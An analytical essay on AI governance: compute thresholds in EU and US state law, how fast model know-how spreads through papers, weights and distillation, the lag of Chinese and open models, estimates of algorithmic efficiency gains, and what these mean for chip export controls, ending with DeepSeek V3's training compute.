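In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) accept that compute is a rough guide to risk. They argue that regulators should use it as an initial filter to find the general-purpose models that deserve a closer look, and then rely on other evidence to decide what to do about each one.

Some models above a compute threshold are harmless, but this is a smaller problem if crossing the threshold only means that a developer has to notify an official and run some tests. The developer of a harmless model loses some time, and the tests should show that the model is harmless. Including a harmless model would do far more damage if the law banned every model above the threshold.

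Calling the threshold a filter is a weaker reply to the complaint that models below it can be dangerous, because regulators have no reason to look at models the filter excludes. The EU handles this better than the American states because the Commission can designate a model based on its abilities alone. That power makes the law less predictable for small developers, who cannot be certain from their compute that they are exempt.

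Some critics would rather test capabilities directly. Such tests come closer to measuring what the law is meant to regulate, but they need skilled staff, and most need a trained model. Someone also has to decide which of the many thousands of models online to test. Compute helps with that decision, so capability tests make more sense as a second step after compute thresholds than as a replacement for them.

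Another proposal is to regulate the developer instead of the model. New York's original spending test partly did this, and the $500 million revenue test is a much weaker version. A law that applied fully to any company with a large enough AI budget could cover all its models, including distilled ones and those that rely heavily on inference. It would still not cover a small company that cheaply built a model with a dangerous ability.

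### Training runs that nobody reports

Developers calculate their own training compute, so a dishonest one could report a lower figure or say nothing. This is difficult at the highest thresholds because the training runs are so large. A run of 10^26 operations would take 10,000 H100s almost ten months. It would also involve many employees, a large electricity supply and often a cloud company, any of which might reveal it. California's law protects certain employees who report serious dangers.

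Penalties give developers another reason to report. In New York, a large developer that fails to file its registration faces a fine of $1,000 a day, which is small for a company with over $500 million in revenue, but lying about catastrophic risk can bring a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation. In Europe, the Commission can designate a model that was never reported to it once it learns that the model exists (EY, 2025). This works well for models on public sale but poorly for those that companies keep secret.

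If legislators lowered the thresholds to keep up with better methods, training runs above them would be harder to detect. A run of 10^24 operations needs only 100 H100s for the same ten months, and a company could easily keep that many in an ordinary server room. The American order's requirement to report very large clusters would not have covered a cluster that small, and the state laws have no such requirement.

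### The White House's voluntary review

In August 2026 the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks before their public release. It did not plan to publish the text, according to an Axios report cited in Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*. Insiders said the framework covered only closed-weight, "state-of-the-art" models that pose a national security risk. Tech Brew said the meaning of "state-of-the-art" was unclear, and there is no public information on whether the framework uses a compute threshold.

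The framework reportedly leaves out open-weight models, though the White House has not confirmed this. Tech Brew suggests that officials may see little point in reviewing a model's safeguards when anyone who downloads the model can remove them. The likelier motive, according to Tech Brew, is to encourage American companies to release more open models and compete with Chinese ones. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had said the administration was "extremely interested" in building up American open-source AI.

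The point about safeguards is sound, but a review could also test how much damage the model can do without them. That information is most valuable for open-weight models because a company that finds a problem cannot withdraw weights people have already downloaded, as it could a closed model. In contrast to the reported American approach, the EU applies its systemic-risk duties to both open-weight and closed-weight models.

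## How fast model know-how spreads

The first premise, that know-how spreads too quickly to control, covers more than published weights. It also covers training methods and the weights of closed models, which spread more slowly and less completely.

### The "no moat" memo

The best-known commercial version of the claim comes from Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google. In a document he circulated inside the company in early April 2023, Sernau argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a moat, meaning a lasting advantage that keeps competitors away. He thought Google was losing its edge to open models such as Meta's LLaMA, according to Fortune (2023). Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the leaked text on May 4 for the research firm SemiAnalysis, under the title *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. They noted that it was one employee's opinion and that they disagreed with it.

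LLaMA's weights had leaked earlier that year, and within weeks hobbyists were adapting them cheaply. Sernau also considered secrecy futile because Google's researchers regularly left for competitors. But most of his evidence concerned adapting a model that already existed. No hobbyist could have trained the largest LLaMA, which took Meta three weeks on about 2,000 A100s.

Open models then took more than a year to match GPT-4, but a capable open reasoning model appeared only four months after OpenAI's first, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*. Sernau's commercial prediction has done worse. Most leading Chinese developers give their best models away, and the top six together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, so customers evidently pay a lot for models that are a few months ahead.

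### Papers and people

Reading a paper about a new method can save a great deal of computing, because the reader learns what worked. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, and that only about $500 million of this went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. A competitor who knew which experiments had succeeded could in principle skip much of that work.

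Just knowing that something is possible can help others reproduce it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. But developers who are catching up still have to experiment. MiniMax and Zhipu, two Chinese developers, use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs. Even a company that learned a rival's methods on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a model with them, and the rival would keep advancing in the meantime.

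Papers also leave out a lot. A company can publish a new algorithm but keep secret its training data and how it selected and cleaned that data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better training data may account for most of the improvement usually credited to algorithms. Some published methods also save more compute in larger training runs, so the companies with the most chips benefit most from them.

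Researchers who change employers take skills that are hard to write down, such as recognizing early that a training run is going wrong. They leave the code, data and weights behind unless they steal them. Researchers move between China and the United States in both directions, but most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay. Epoch AI thinks this is partly because junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living.

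China also has plenty of its own talent. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese developers were making genuine innovations and that American researchers recognized this. Some of what looks like the spread of American know-how may therefore be independent invention.

### Weights and outputs

Open weights give everyone the finished model at once. In November 2026, at least 16 companies based outside China were offering DeepSeek's latest model (Bresnick 2026, *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*). The weights don't include the training data or the experience of building the model, so someone who downloads them can use and modify the model but may not be able to build its successor. How fast know-how spreads also depends on what developers choose to publish. Meta, once the leading American advocate of open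 models, has backed away from that position, and Alibaba has shown signs of doing the same.

Distillation, or training on another model's outputs, can transfer some of a closed model's abilities without access to its weights. In an experiment described in Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful model. The small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent.

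How much a student model can learn depends partly on its size. Epoch AI compares DeepSeek's R1, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token, with smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs. On a set of very hard science questions, R1 scored 71.5 percent, a student with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8 percent.

Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can cut the compute needed for broad ability several-fold, but probably not tenfold. The developer still has to train the student model, and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, notes that the result depends on the developer's compute as well as on how many outputs it gets from the stronger model. Learning to reason well in many settings also usually takes large-scale reinforcement learning. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*,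 accepts that a stronger model's outputs are a very good starting point for reasoning, but argues that distillation is far from the main cause of Chinese AI progress.

In an April 2026 memo, the White House similarly conceded that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer consistently true, citing the cyber skills of Zhipu's GLM 5.1. A distilled model can outperform the original at a particular task if its developer adds good training of its own.

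Chinese companies have collected these outputs in very large numbers. Helen Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic later reported, in September 2026, that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages in five months.

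Someone who steals the weights of a closed model gets all of its abilities, just as if the developer had published them. The stolen model loses value as the developer releases better ones, unless the thief can improve it. Andrew Lohn (2026) told a congressional commission that Chinese hackers have taken American companies' intellectual property for years, including from technology giants in 2009. But the White House's complaint in April 2026 was about distillation, which, as Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) points out, doesn't give the copier the original's weights, architecture or training data.

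### How far behind the followers are

Most published lag estimates are backward-looking. As scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, they measure how long ago the best models first reached the follower's current level. How long the follower will take to reach today's best level can only be forecast.

Epoch AI compared open and closed models in October 2025 and again in May 2026 using its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists results for cyber skills and for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports tests of models on 70 short hacking tasks and on longer attacks against simulated networks.

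| Date | Source | What it compares | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General ability | 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General ability, since January 2026 | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cyber skills | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Cyber skills | 6 to 7 months |

AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, did about as well on short tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of about four months. On simulated networks it only matched Opus 4.5 from the previous November, a lag of about seven months. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in 2025, so open models were catching up by June 2026.

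The autumn results suggest that the gap then widened, but they are weak evidence of a trend because Epoch AI and AISI used different cyber tests and the furniture test had no earlier result to compare with. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that in August AISI and its American counterpart tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, the best open model so far at offensive cyber tasks, and found it well behind the leading American models. By late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, was describing a lag of three to six months that might grow to about nine.

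Chinese models as a group, whether open or closed, have trailed American ones by 7 months on average since 2023, according to Epoch AI. The gap has ranged from 4 to 14 months.

These lags may understate the gap for several reasons. A lag measured back to when the leader had the same score leaves out the leader's latest jump. In June 2026, for example, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another general index, the same as an American model released 3.4 months earlier, but the best American model by then scored 60 (yaroslavvb, *How far behind is open-source AI?*, 2026). American companies also often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, so ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to the American lead. *How far behind are open models* found that public benchmarks understated the gap by almost half compared with private ones, whose questions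 developers can't train for.

Some errors also make open models look worse than they are. Testers often run open models through outside companies, whose versions may perform worse than the originals. AISI also thinks more effort to get the best out of the open models would have raised their scores slightly.

### Knowledge or chips

A short lag doesn't necessarily support the first premise, because followers can keep up by getting more chips as well as by learning from the leaders. Chinese companies rent restricted chips abroad and obtain some through smuggling, so their models may be close to the frontier partly because the controls don't fully cut off their access to chips.

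According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimates that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much AI compute as Chinese ones. It calculates that this should put them 13 months ahead, but that distillation lets the Chinese companies make up about 6.5 of those months. Saif Khan, who helped design the chip controls, similarly thinks the gap could almost double without distillation.

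A simple calculation gives nearly the same 13 months. Suppose the leaders use four times as much training compute each year and their methods become three times as efficient, so that their effective compute grows twelvefold. If a follower has equally good methods but the leaders have r times its compute, its lag in months is

L = 12 × log r ÷ log 12

which gives 13.4 months for r = 16, and 6.7 months for r = 4.

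An observed lag of six or seven months therefore fits two very different explanations. Chinese developers might have a sixteenth of the compute and make up half the difference by distilling American models. Or they might have a quarter of the compute, including chips that nobody has counted, and gain nothing from distillation. The Institute for Progress included rented chips in its estimate, but smuggled chips are hard to count. The calculation also assumes that the follower's methods are as good as the leaders', whether it copied them or developed its own.

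The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that repeated distillation explains such a steady lag of a few months better than independent innovation does. But the formula gives a steady lag whenever the ratio of compute stays the same. Epoch AI guesses that the overall compute gap hasn't changed much, and that this is why the capability gap hasn't either.

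### What developers can keep to themselves

In 2026 American developers made distillation much harder. Other developers want a reasoning model's written reasoning because a model trained on it can learn the steps as well as the result. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide the full reasoning and run programs that flag attempts to extract it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 percent to under 1 percent. No outsider has confirmed either figure.

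Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the safeguards. Gray-market resellers in China offer access to Claude, and researchers have shown that a model can reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Hiding the reasoning also protects programming skill less well, because customers can see the code, test whether it works, and see most of the steps the model takes. Since customers have to see the answers they buy, a company could stop the leak entirely only by keeping its best models private, which would cost it most of its income. Even the present measures may cost Anthropic 5 to 7 percent of its revenue.

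One company's safeguards against distillation also do little if its competitors have none. Moonshot has begun distilling Google's and Meta's models because Anthropic's and OpenAI's have become harder to use, according to a source cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times). Moonshot has denied that distillation accounts for Kimi K3's performance.

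Governments can discourage distillation further by threatening penalties. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reported that in July 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions and Entity List designations for Chinese companies whose covert distillation amounted to theft. Chinese officials defend distillation as a standard technique, and it is common in the United States too. A rule against it would have to distinguish breaches of a company's terms of service from ordinary research, which is harder than counting chips.

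Developers have more control over closed weights, which they never have to show to customers. They can limit how fast data can leave the servers that hold the weights. A model with 3 trillion parameters, about the size Zhipu planned for its next flagship, takes up 6 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. Copying it through a connection limited to 10 megabits a second would take about eight weeks. The same connection could carry text to thousands of users at once, because text takes up so little space. Such a limit wouldn't stop an insider who walked out with a disk. Developers also have to guard many copies of a model in many data centers.

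If these defenses work even moderately well, controlling compute is not the only way to slow a rival. Rivals can partly get around both chip controls and these defenses, so whether chip controls are still the best option depends on how much each measure slows a rival and what drawbacks it has. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in both, asks the government for tighter chip controls and for action against distillation.

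### Evidence that would separate them

If know-how spread freely, any company that can buy all the chips it wants should be able to match the leaders. Yet Epoch AI thinks xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size. xAI had very large clusters but apparently not all of its competitors' methods, which counts against the premise that know-how spreads freely. Export controls can't explain this, because xAI is an American company.

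Zhang Yiming, the founder of TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, told staff in July 2026 that the company would not use distillation to improve its models, and acknowledged that it was falling behind as a result. That suggests distillation had been giving its rivals real help. But the account comes from a Chinese technology blog that paraphrased him, and AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* mentions another reported motive for the decision, to avoid trouble with the White House.

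Chan said in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that the real benchmark would be how well Chinese models trained entirely on Chinese chips perform. If such a model trailed American models by only a short time, restricted chips could not be the reason. Investigators would also need to know where the model's training data came from to tell whether its developer had learned from American models or worked out the methods itself.

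The restrictions of late 2026 may offer a better test because they affect different stages of training. Chan expects limits on distillation to first hurt post-training, which developers use to improve an existing model, and limits on rented compute to hurt the large training runs behind new flagships. Lost access to American models' outputs is therefore the likelier cause if updates become less impressive while new flagships arrive on time, and limited access to chips is likelier if the flagships are late.

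So far, the effects of chip controls and safeguards against distillation are hard to separate. Zhipu missed its November target for GLM-5.5 partly because of these safeguards, a source told The Business Times. The same source expected the new rule on remote access to chips to delay the model further, possibly beyond the first quarter of 2027. Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute, but a source said safeguards against distillation had also slowed the company.

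Comparing companies should help separate the effect of rented chips from that of access to American models' outputs. Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on Nvidia chips in foreign data centers, while Zhipu and DeepSeek have worked with Huawei to train on its chips. If Moonshot and Alibaba fall much further behind than the other two in 2027, their earlier success probably depended heavily on rented chips. If all four fall behind together, lost access to American outputs becomes a more likely explanation, though Huawei's chips may also prove worse than their buyers hope. To tell these explanations apart, outsiders would need each company's records of the chips it used and the outputs it collected, and none of the four has much reason to publish them.

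## Whether efficiency gains make chip controls ineffective

Critics' main objection to chip controls is that they only delay a country under embargo, because much of the know-how that spreads between developers consists of ways to train a model with less compute. Suppose such a country can assemble only a tenth of the compute that an American company used for its newest model. If, within a year or two, better methods cut the compute needed for the same abilities to a tenth, the country can train a model equal to that one on the chips it already has.

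Older kinds of AI quickly became cheap to train. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) report in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that training a program to label photographs with 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, because chips became cheaper and methods improved. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if such a trend reached the point where one consumer graphics card was enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

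### How researchers estimate the gain

Researchers measure gains in algorithmic efficiency by how fast the compute needed for a fixed level of capability falls. If it falls to a third in a year, the gain is 3x a year. They can rarely observe this directly, because nobody trains a full-sized model with old methods just to compare it with a new one. Instead, they infer the gain from the release dates, test scores and training compute of existing models. Companies often keep the compute secret, and most tests become too easy within a year or two.

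The usual historical estimate of efficiency gains is 3x a year. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, which fitted a statistical model to language models from 2012 to 2023. The estimate covers only pre-training, the main run in which a model learns to predict text. It is uncertain even for 2012 to 2023, with Epoch AI giving a 95 percent interval of 1.5x to 64x.

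In December 2025 Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score. They assumed that among models trained with the same methods and data,

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is how much capability rises with compute, and b rises as methods improve. Three families of Meta's Llama models gave an average k of 0.168. Among the leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year. But k rests on only twelve Llama models. The Llama 2 family alone gives 4x a year and the Llama 3.1 family gives 20x, and the full range runs from 1x to 50x.

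The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. For each of a series of scores on a public index, the paper finds the models that reached the score with less compute than any earlier model and draws a line through them. The median line implies that the compute needed to reach a given score falls by a factor of 16 each year, and a weighted average implies a factor of about 60. The author's best guess, after considering other evidence, is 20, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200.

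These lines are very noisy. One implies a gain of 30,000x a year. It starts with xAI's Grok 3, which used a great deal of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released a model with scores in the same range that had probably used far less, but methods did not improve tenfold in that week.

### Why the estimates differ

MIRI measured catch-up, meaning how much compute others need to reach a level that some developer has already reached. Followers can use published methods and the leader's outputs, so they need less compute than the first developer did. Ho and colleagues left out models they knew were distilled because they wanted to know how capability depends on a model's own training run. MIRI objects that existing models will normally help to train later ones. A measure that includes distilled models is more relevant to a country under embargo. The rate of efficiency gains on that measure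 could also fall if American companies keep their models' outputs away from distillers.

Other differences inflate the catch-up figure. The training count omits the inference compute that reasoning models use before they answer. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* compares two models from Alibaba, released seven and a half months apart. The later one scored higher with about a tenth of the training compute, an efficiency gain of roughly 40x a year. However, it writes so much more text per answer that it costs more to run than the older model. A country short of chips therefore saves less than the training figures suggest.

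Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and co-author of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, made this objection in the comments under the post. He added that developers increasingly train for the tests, and that test questions leak into training data. He also suspected that two wasteful models, Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1, had caused the high result, but withdrew that claim when the author reran the analysis without them and the median stayed at 16x, though the weighted average fell to 44x. Shah accepts that 3x is too low for catch-up. The author forecast that the compute needed for one particular score would fall 20-fold in a year, while Shah forecast about 13-fold.

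Two papers give lower figures. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They found that methods shared across the industry cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between the first and last parts of that period, or about 3.5x a year. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled four estimates and got about 2.5x. Neither paper refutes the catch-up figures, because Mertens and colleagues excluded reasoning models and counted each company's private methods separately, while Tadepalli focused mainly on the compute needed to run a model.

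| Source | What it measures | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 | 3x | 1.5x to 64x |
| Ho and colleagues | Leading models, without distilled ones | 6x | 1x to 50x |
| MIRI | Cheapest model to reach each score, 2023 to 2025 | 16x (median) or 60x (weighted) | 2x to 200x |
| Mertens and colleagues | Shared methods, without reasoning models | 3.5x | Not given |
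| Tadepalli | Mainly compute for running a model | 2.5x | 1.5x to 7.5x |
| Epoch AI | All training, an informal guess | 10x | 2x to 50x |

MIRI's range goes with its overall guess of 20x. Epoch AI gives a reason to doubt that the higher figures hold over long periods. GPT-2 and DeepSeek's V3 came out almost six years apart, so a steady gain of 10x a year would have made methods about a million times as efficient over that time. The two models' designs do not look different enough to explain a gain that large, though better training data may account for much of the gap.

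### How long a shortage of compute delays a follower

The calculation for falling compute thresholds also gives the delay under an embargo. If a follower has a fraction 1 ÷ R of the leader's compute and gets each improvement in methods at once, it can train an equal model after t years, where g is the yearly gain in efficiency and

t = ln R ÷ ln g

A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute (R = 10) therefore waits about 2.1 years if g is 3 and about seven months if g is 60.

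The follower will usually be adding chips too. If its compute grows by a factor of h each year, the delay becomes

t = ln R ÷ (ln g + ln h)

The earlier lag formula for Chinese models is one case of this, with compute growing fourfold and methods improving threefold a year. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the training compute of the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. The table gives the delay in years for R = 10.

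| Yearly gain in efficiency (g) | Follower's compute stays fixed | Follower's compute doubles each year | Follower's compute grows fivefold each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| 6x | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 16x | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 60x | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

An embargo can lengthen the delay by shrinking the follower's stock of chips or by slowing its growth. The effect of either depends heavily on g, the rate at which efficiency improves. If efficiency improves 3x a year, an embargo that completely stopped fivefold annual growth in the follower's compute would extend the delay from about 10 months to 25. At 60x, it would extend the delay from about 5 months to 7. Each further halving of the follower's compute would add nearly eight months at 3x but only two at 60x. Even a strict embargo on training chips should therefore add very little delay if the highest estimates of g are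 right, but can reasonably be expected to add a year or more if the lowest are.

The formula leaves out delays that set the follower back. New methods often reach the follower late, and a training run then takes months. Any such delay has to be added to the figures in the table. The formula also assumes that a method helps small and large developers equally.

### Why the developer with more chips gains too

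The usual reply to the efficiency objection is that the leader can use better methods too. Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of rising efficiency. The access effect is that a given capability takes less investment each year, so more people can afford it. The performance effect is that a given investment buys everyone more capability each year.

Suppose an American company can spend 10^26 operations on training a model and a rival can spend 10^25. If neither adds chips and both use methods that become six times as efficient each year, the rival can train the American company's original model after 1.3 years. By then, the American company's 10^26 operations go as far as 10^27 would have at the start, so it still has ten times the rival's effective compute. Faster improvement in methods would shorten the lead in months but leave the tenfold gap in effective compute unchanged.

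In practice, the gap between the biggest spenders and other developers may widen. Pilz and colleagues note that the biggest spenders have raised their spending fastest and increasingly keep their best methods to themselves. The researchers therefore expect new capabilities, including dangerous ones, to appear first in the models of developers with the most compute.

Mertens and colleagues offer some evidence for the performance effect. They attribute 80 to 90 percent of the performance of frontier models to training compute, and the rest to shared methods, private methods and traits specific to each model. They compared the top model of 2023 in their data, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the top model of early 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The score on a broad exam rose from 30 to 85 percent, and by their figures training compute rose almost 5,000-fold. The growth in compute alone could account for the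 whole improvement.

GPT-4.5's training compute is uncertain because OpenAI has not published it. Mertens and colleagues used an outside estimate equivalent to about 4 × 10^27 operations, while a commenter on MIRI's post assumed about 2 × 10^26, a twentieth as much. With the lower number, compute would still account for about three-quarters of the gain in their equation. When they repeated the analysis without any estimates from that source, compute remained the main driver of frontier performance. They conclude that no company or country is likely to stay dominant in AI without better access to compute.

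The same ratio of compute can give a leader a smaller advantage as methods improve. Some tasks have a ceiling on performance. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a developer with a thousand times the compute gains almost nothing on that task. Returns also diminish before performance reaches a ceiling. Under OpenAI's scaling law, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute has a loss 12 percent higher, however good both developers' methods become. But the absolute difference shrinks as both losses fall, and it is about 29 percent smaller after both developers' effective compute rises a thousandfold.

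*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) predicts that developers with little compute will catch up in the long run, as long as some progress in methods reaches everyone. Leading developers would slow this down by keeping their best methods secret. How much a smaller difference in loss matters depends on what the models are used for. Pilz and colleagues observe that in direct contests, such as automated trading, a slightly better system can take most of the winnings. Some military uses may be similar.

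### Methods that work best at large scale

If some published methods save a larger fraction of compute in bigger training runs, the follower gains less from them than the leader does. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, presents evidence that much of the progress in language models has come from such methods. They trained small models with the transformer and with the LSTM, the design it replaced. According to Epoch AI's account, the LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute as the transformer in the comparison at 10^15 operations, and 26 times as much at 3 × 10^16.

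Those two results imply that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows about 2.6-fold with every tenfold increase in compute. Suppose a leader has ten times a follower's compute and both switch from LSTMs to transformers. Both get better models, but the leader's advantage grows from 10-fold to about 26-fold, measured by the compute LSTMs would have needed to match those models.

Extending the trend to 10^23 operations gives a total efficiency gain of over 20,000-fold from all the innovations studied. Most of it comes from the transformer and a later correction to the balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from. A large part of the progress that earlier studies attributed to a steady flow of new ideas may therefore have come from using more compute with these two innovations.

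This finding is contested. *Algorithmic progress in language models* also looked for methods that improve the returns to scale and judged the effect negligible, but its data came from released models, and Epoch AI thinks such data are too sparse to detect the effect reliably. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers the case for scale-dependence conclusive, which goes too far. The experiments behind it stopped at 10^18 operations, so the results for 10^23 depend on extending the curves a hundred-thousandfold, and the largest training runs today exceed 10^26. The experiments also left out improvements in post-training, and the estimate of gains from better data came from earlier literature.

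Better data seems to improve models a lot, and it might help small developers as much as large ones. Epoch AI notes that models kept improving over a year in which training compute grew little, which is hard to explain by methods that help only with more compute. The efficiency gains that do depend on scale probably make an embargo somewhat more effective than the delay formula suggests, but nobody has measured by how much at the size of today's models.

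### The compute needed to find new methods

A shortage of chips could also hold back research. Sastry and colleagues point out that developers with more compute can test more ideas. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used to develop each one. Half of them would still have been possible under a cap of eight H100s, which fit in one server, or a cap equal to the number of operations used to train GPT-2 in 2019. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to dramatically slow progress in methods.

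A count of innovations gives a small adjustment the same weight as the transformer. Researchers at the University of Chicago's XLab paid more attention to importance in their literature review, Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. They report that the largest advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate, and could not simply be scaled up from smaller versions. Barnett also found that the compute requirements of the more demanding innovations double every year. The count and the review are compatible if most innovations take little compute to find and a few that take a lot provide most of the benefit.

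The compute needed to discover new methods matters less for an embargo on one country than it would for a worldwide cap. A Chinese developer doesn't need the compute to invent a method that an American company has published. It may need some to check which methods are worth using, since Gundlach and colleagues warn that the best ones can look unimpressive in small tests. If the leading companies stop publishing, the Chinese developer has to use more of its own compute to discover methods.

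### Keeping a lead and keeping a capability out of reach

Chip controls can aim to keep American models ahead of Chinese ones (a relative lead) or to keep a rival from getting a particular dangerous capability at all (absolute denial). Efficiency gains affect these two aims very differently. Sullivan wanted a relative lead, while the Bureau of Industry and Security's warnings about Chinese weapons are closer to absolute denial.

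The performance effect protects a relative lead, while the access effect steadily defeats attempts to deny others a capability entirely. Mertens and colleagues found both in the same data. Compute accounted for most of the progress at the top, but the smallest amount of compute that any major developer needed for a modest score of about 15 percent on the exam fell 50-fold. When they included small developers, it fell 8,000-fold. The 50-fold figure overstates the saving because Nvidia made the model behind it by shrinking and distilling a larger one, whose compute isn't counted. Anyone who obtains the small model still benefits.

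Eight H100s running for a year at 40 percent of their peak speed perform about 10^23 operations. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 operations, a thousand times as many. By the delay formula, a group with those eight chips could train an equivalent after 6.3 years if g is 3, after 3.9 years if it is 6, and after 2.5 years if it is 16. The longer waits are especially uncertain, because no study shows that methods can keep improving at the same rate for one fixed ability until it needs a thousandth of the computation. A company or university in most countries can legally buy eight H100s, so controls aimed at China would not prevent such training elsewhere, even if China could buy none. If someone published a model with the ability, others could use it without waiting to train their own.

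Even if chip controls only delay the spread of a capability, the delay can still be valuable. Pilz and colleagues recommend using the time before a new capability spreads to prepare defenses. In computer security, leading developers' stronger models could find and fix weaknesses before weaker models can exploit them. A lead helps less where attack is easier than defense. For example, even a very good protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. For such dangers, Pilz and colleagues suggest controlling what an attacker would need besides a model, such as by screening orders for synthetic DNA and restricting laboratory equipment.

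## DeepSeek as a test of the efficiency objection

Critics of chip controls often cite DeepSeek as evidence that better methods can make up for restricted chips. In December 2024 it released V3, an open-weight model that did about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on many of the company's own tests. A month later it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. DeepSeek published far more about its training than American companies usually do, so outsiders can check part of its account.

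### What V3 and R1 took to train

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. According to DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 H800s, the version of the H100 that Nvidia could sell to China until October 2023. The main run took 2.664 million chip-hours, and later stages brought the total to 2.788 million. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.576 million.

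DeepSeek said explicitly that this figure leaves out earlier research and experiments. Many accounts still treated it as the cost of catching up with American companies, and some attached it to R1, including *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, a summary of the debate by the think tank ICLE. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that DeepSeek's total company spending was not so different from that of American AI developers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*.

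The usual formula gives a training compute of

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek engineers, gives a slightly higher count of 250 billion operations per token, or 3.7 × 10^24 in total. This count probably includes the work of comparing each token with earlier ones, which the formula omits.

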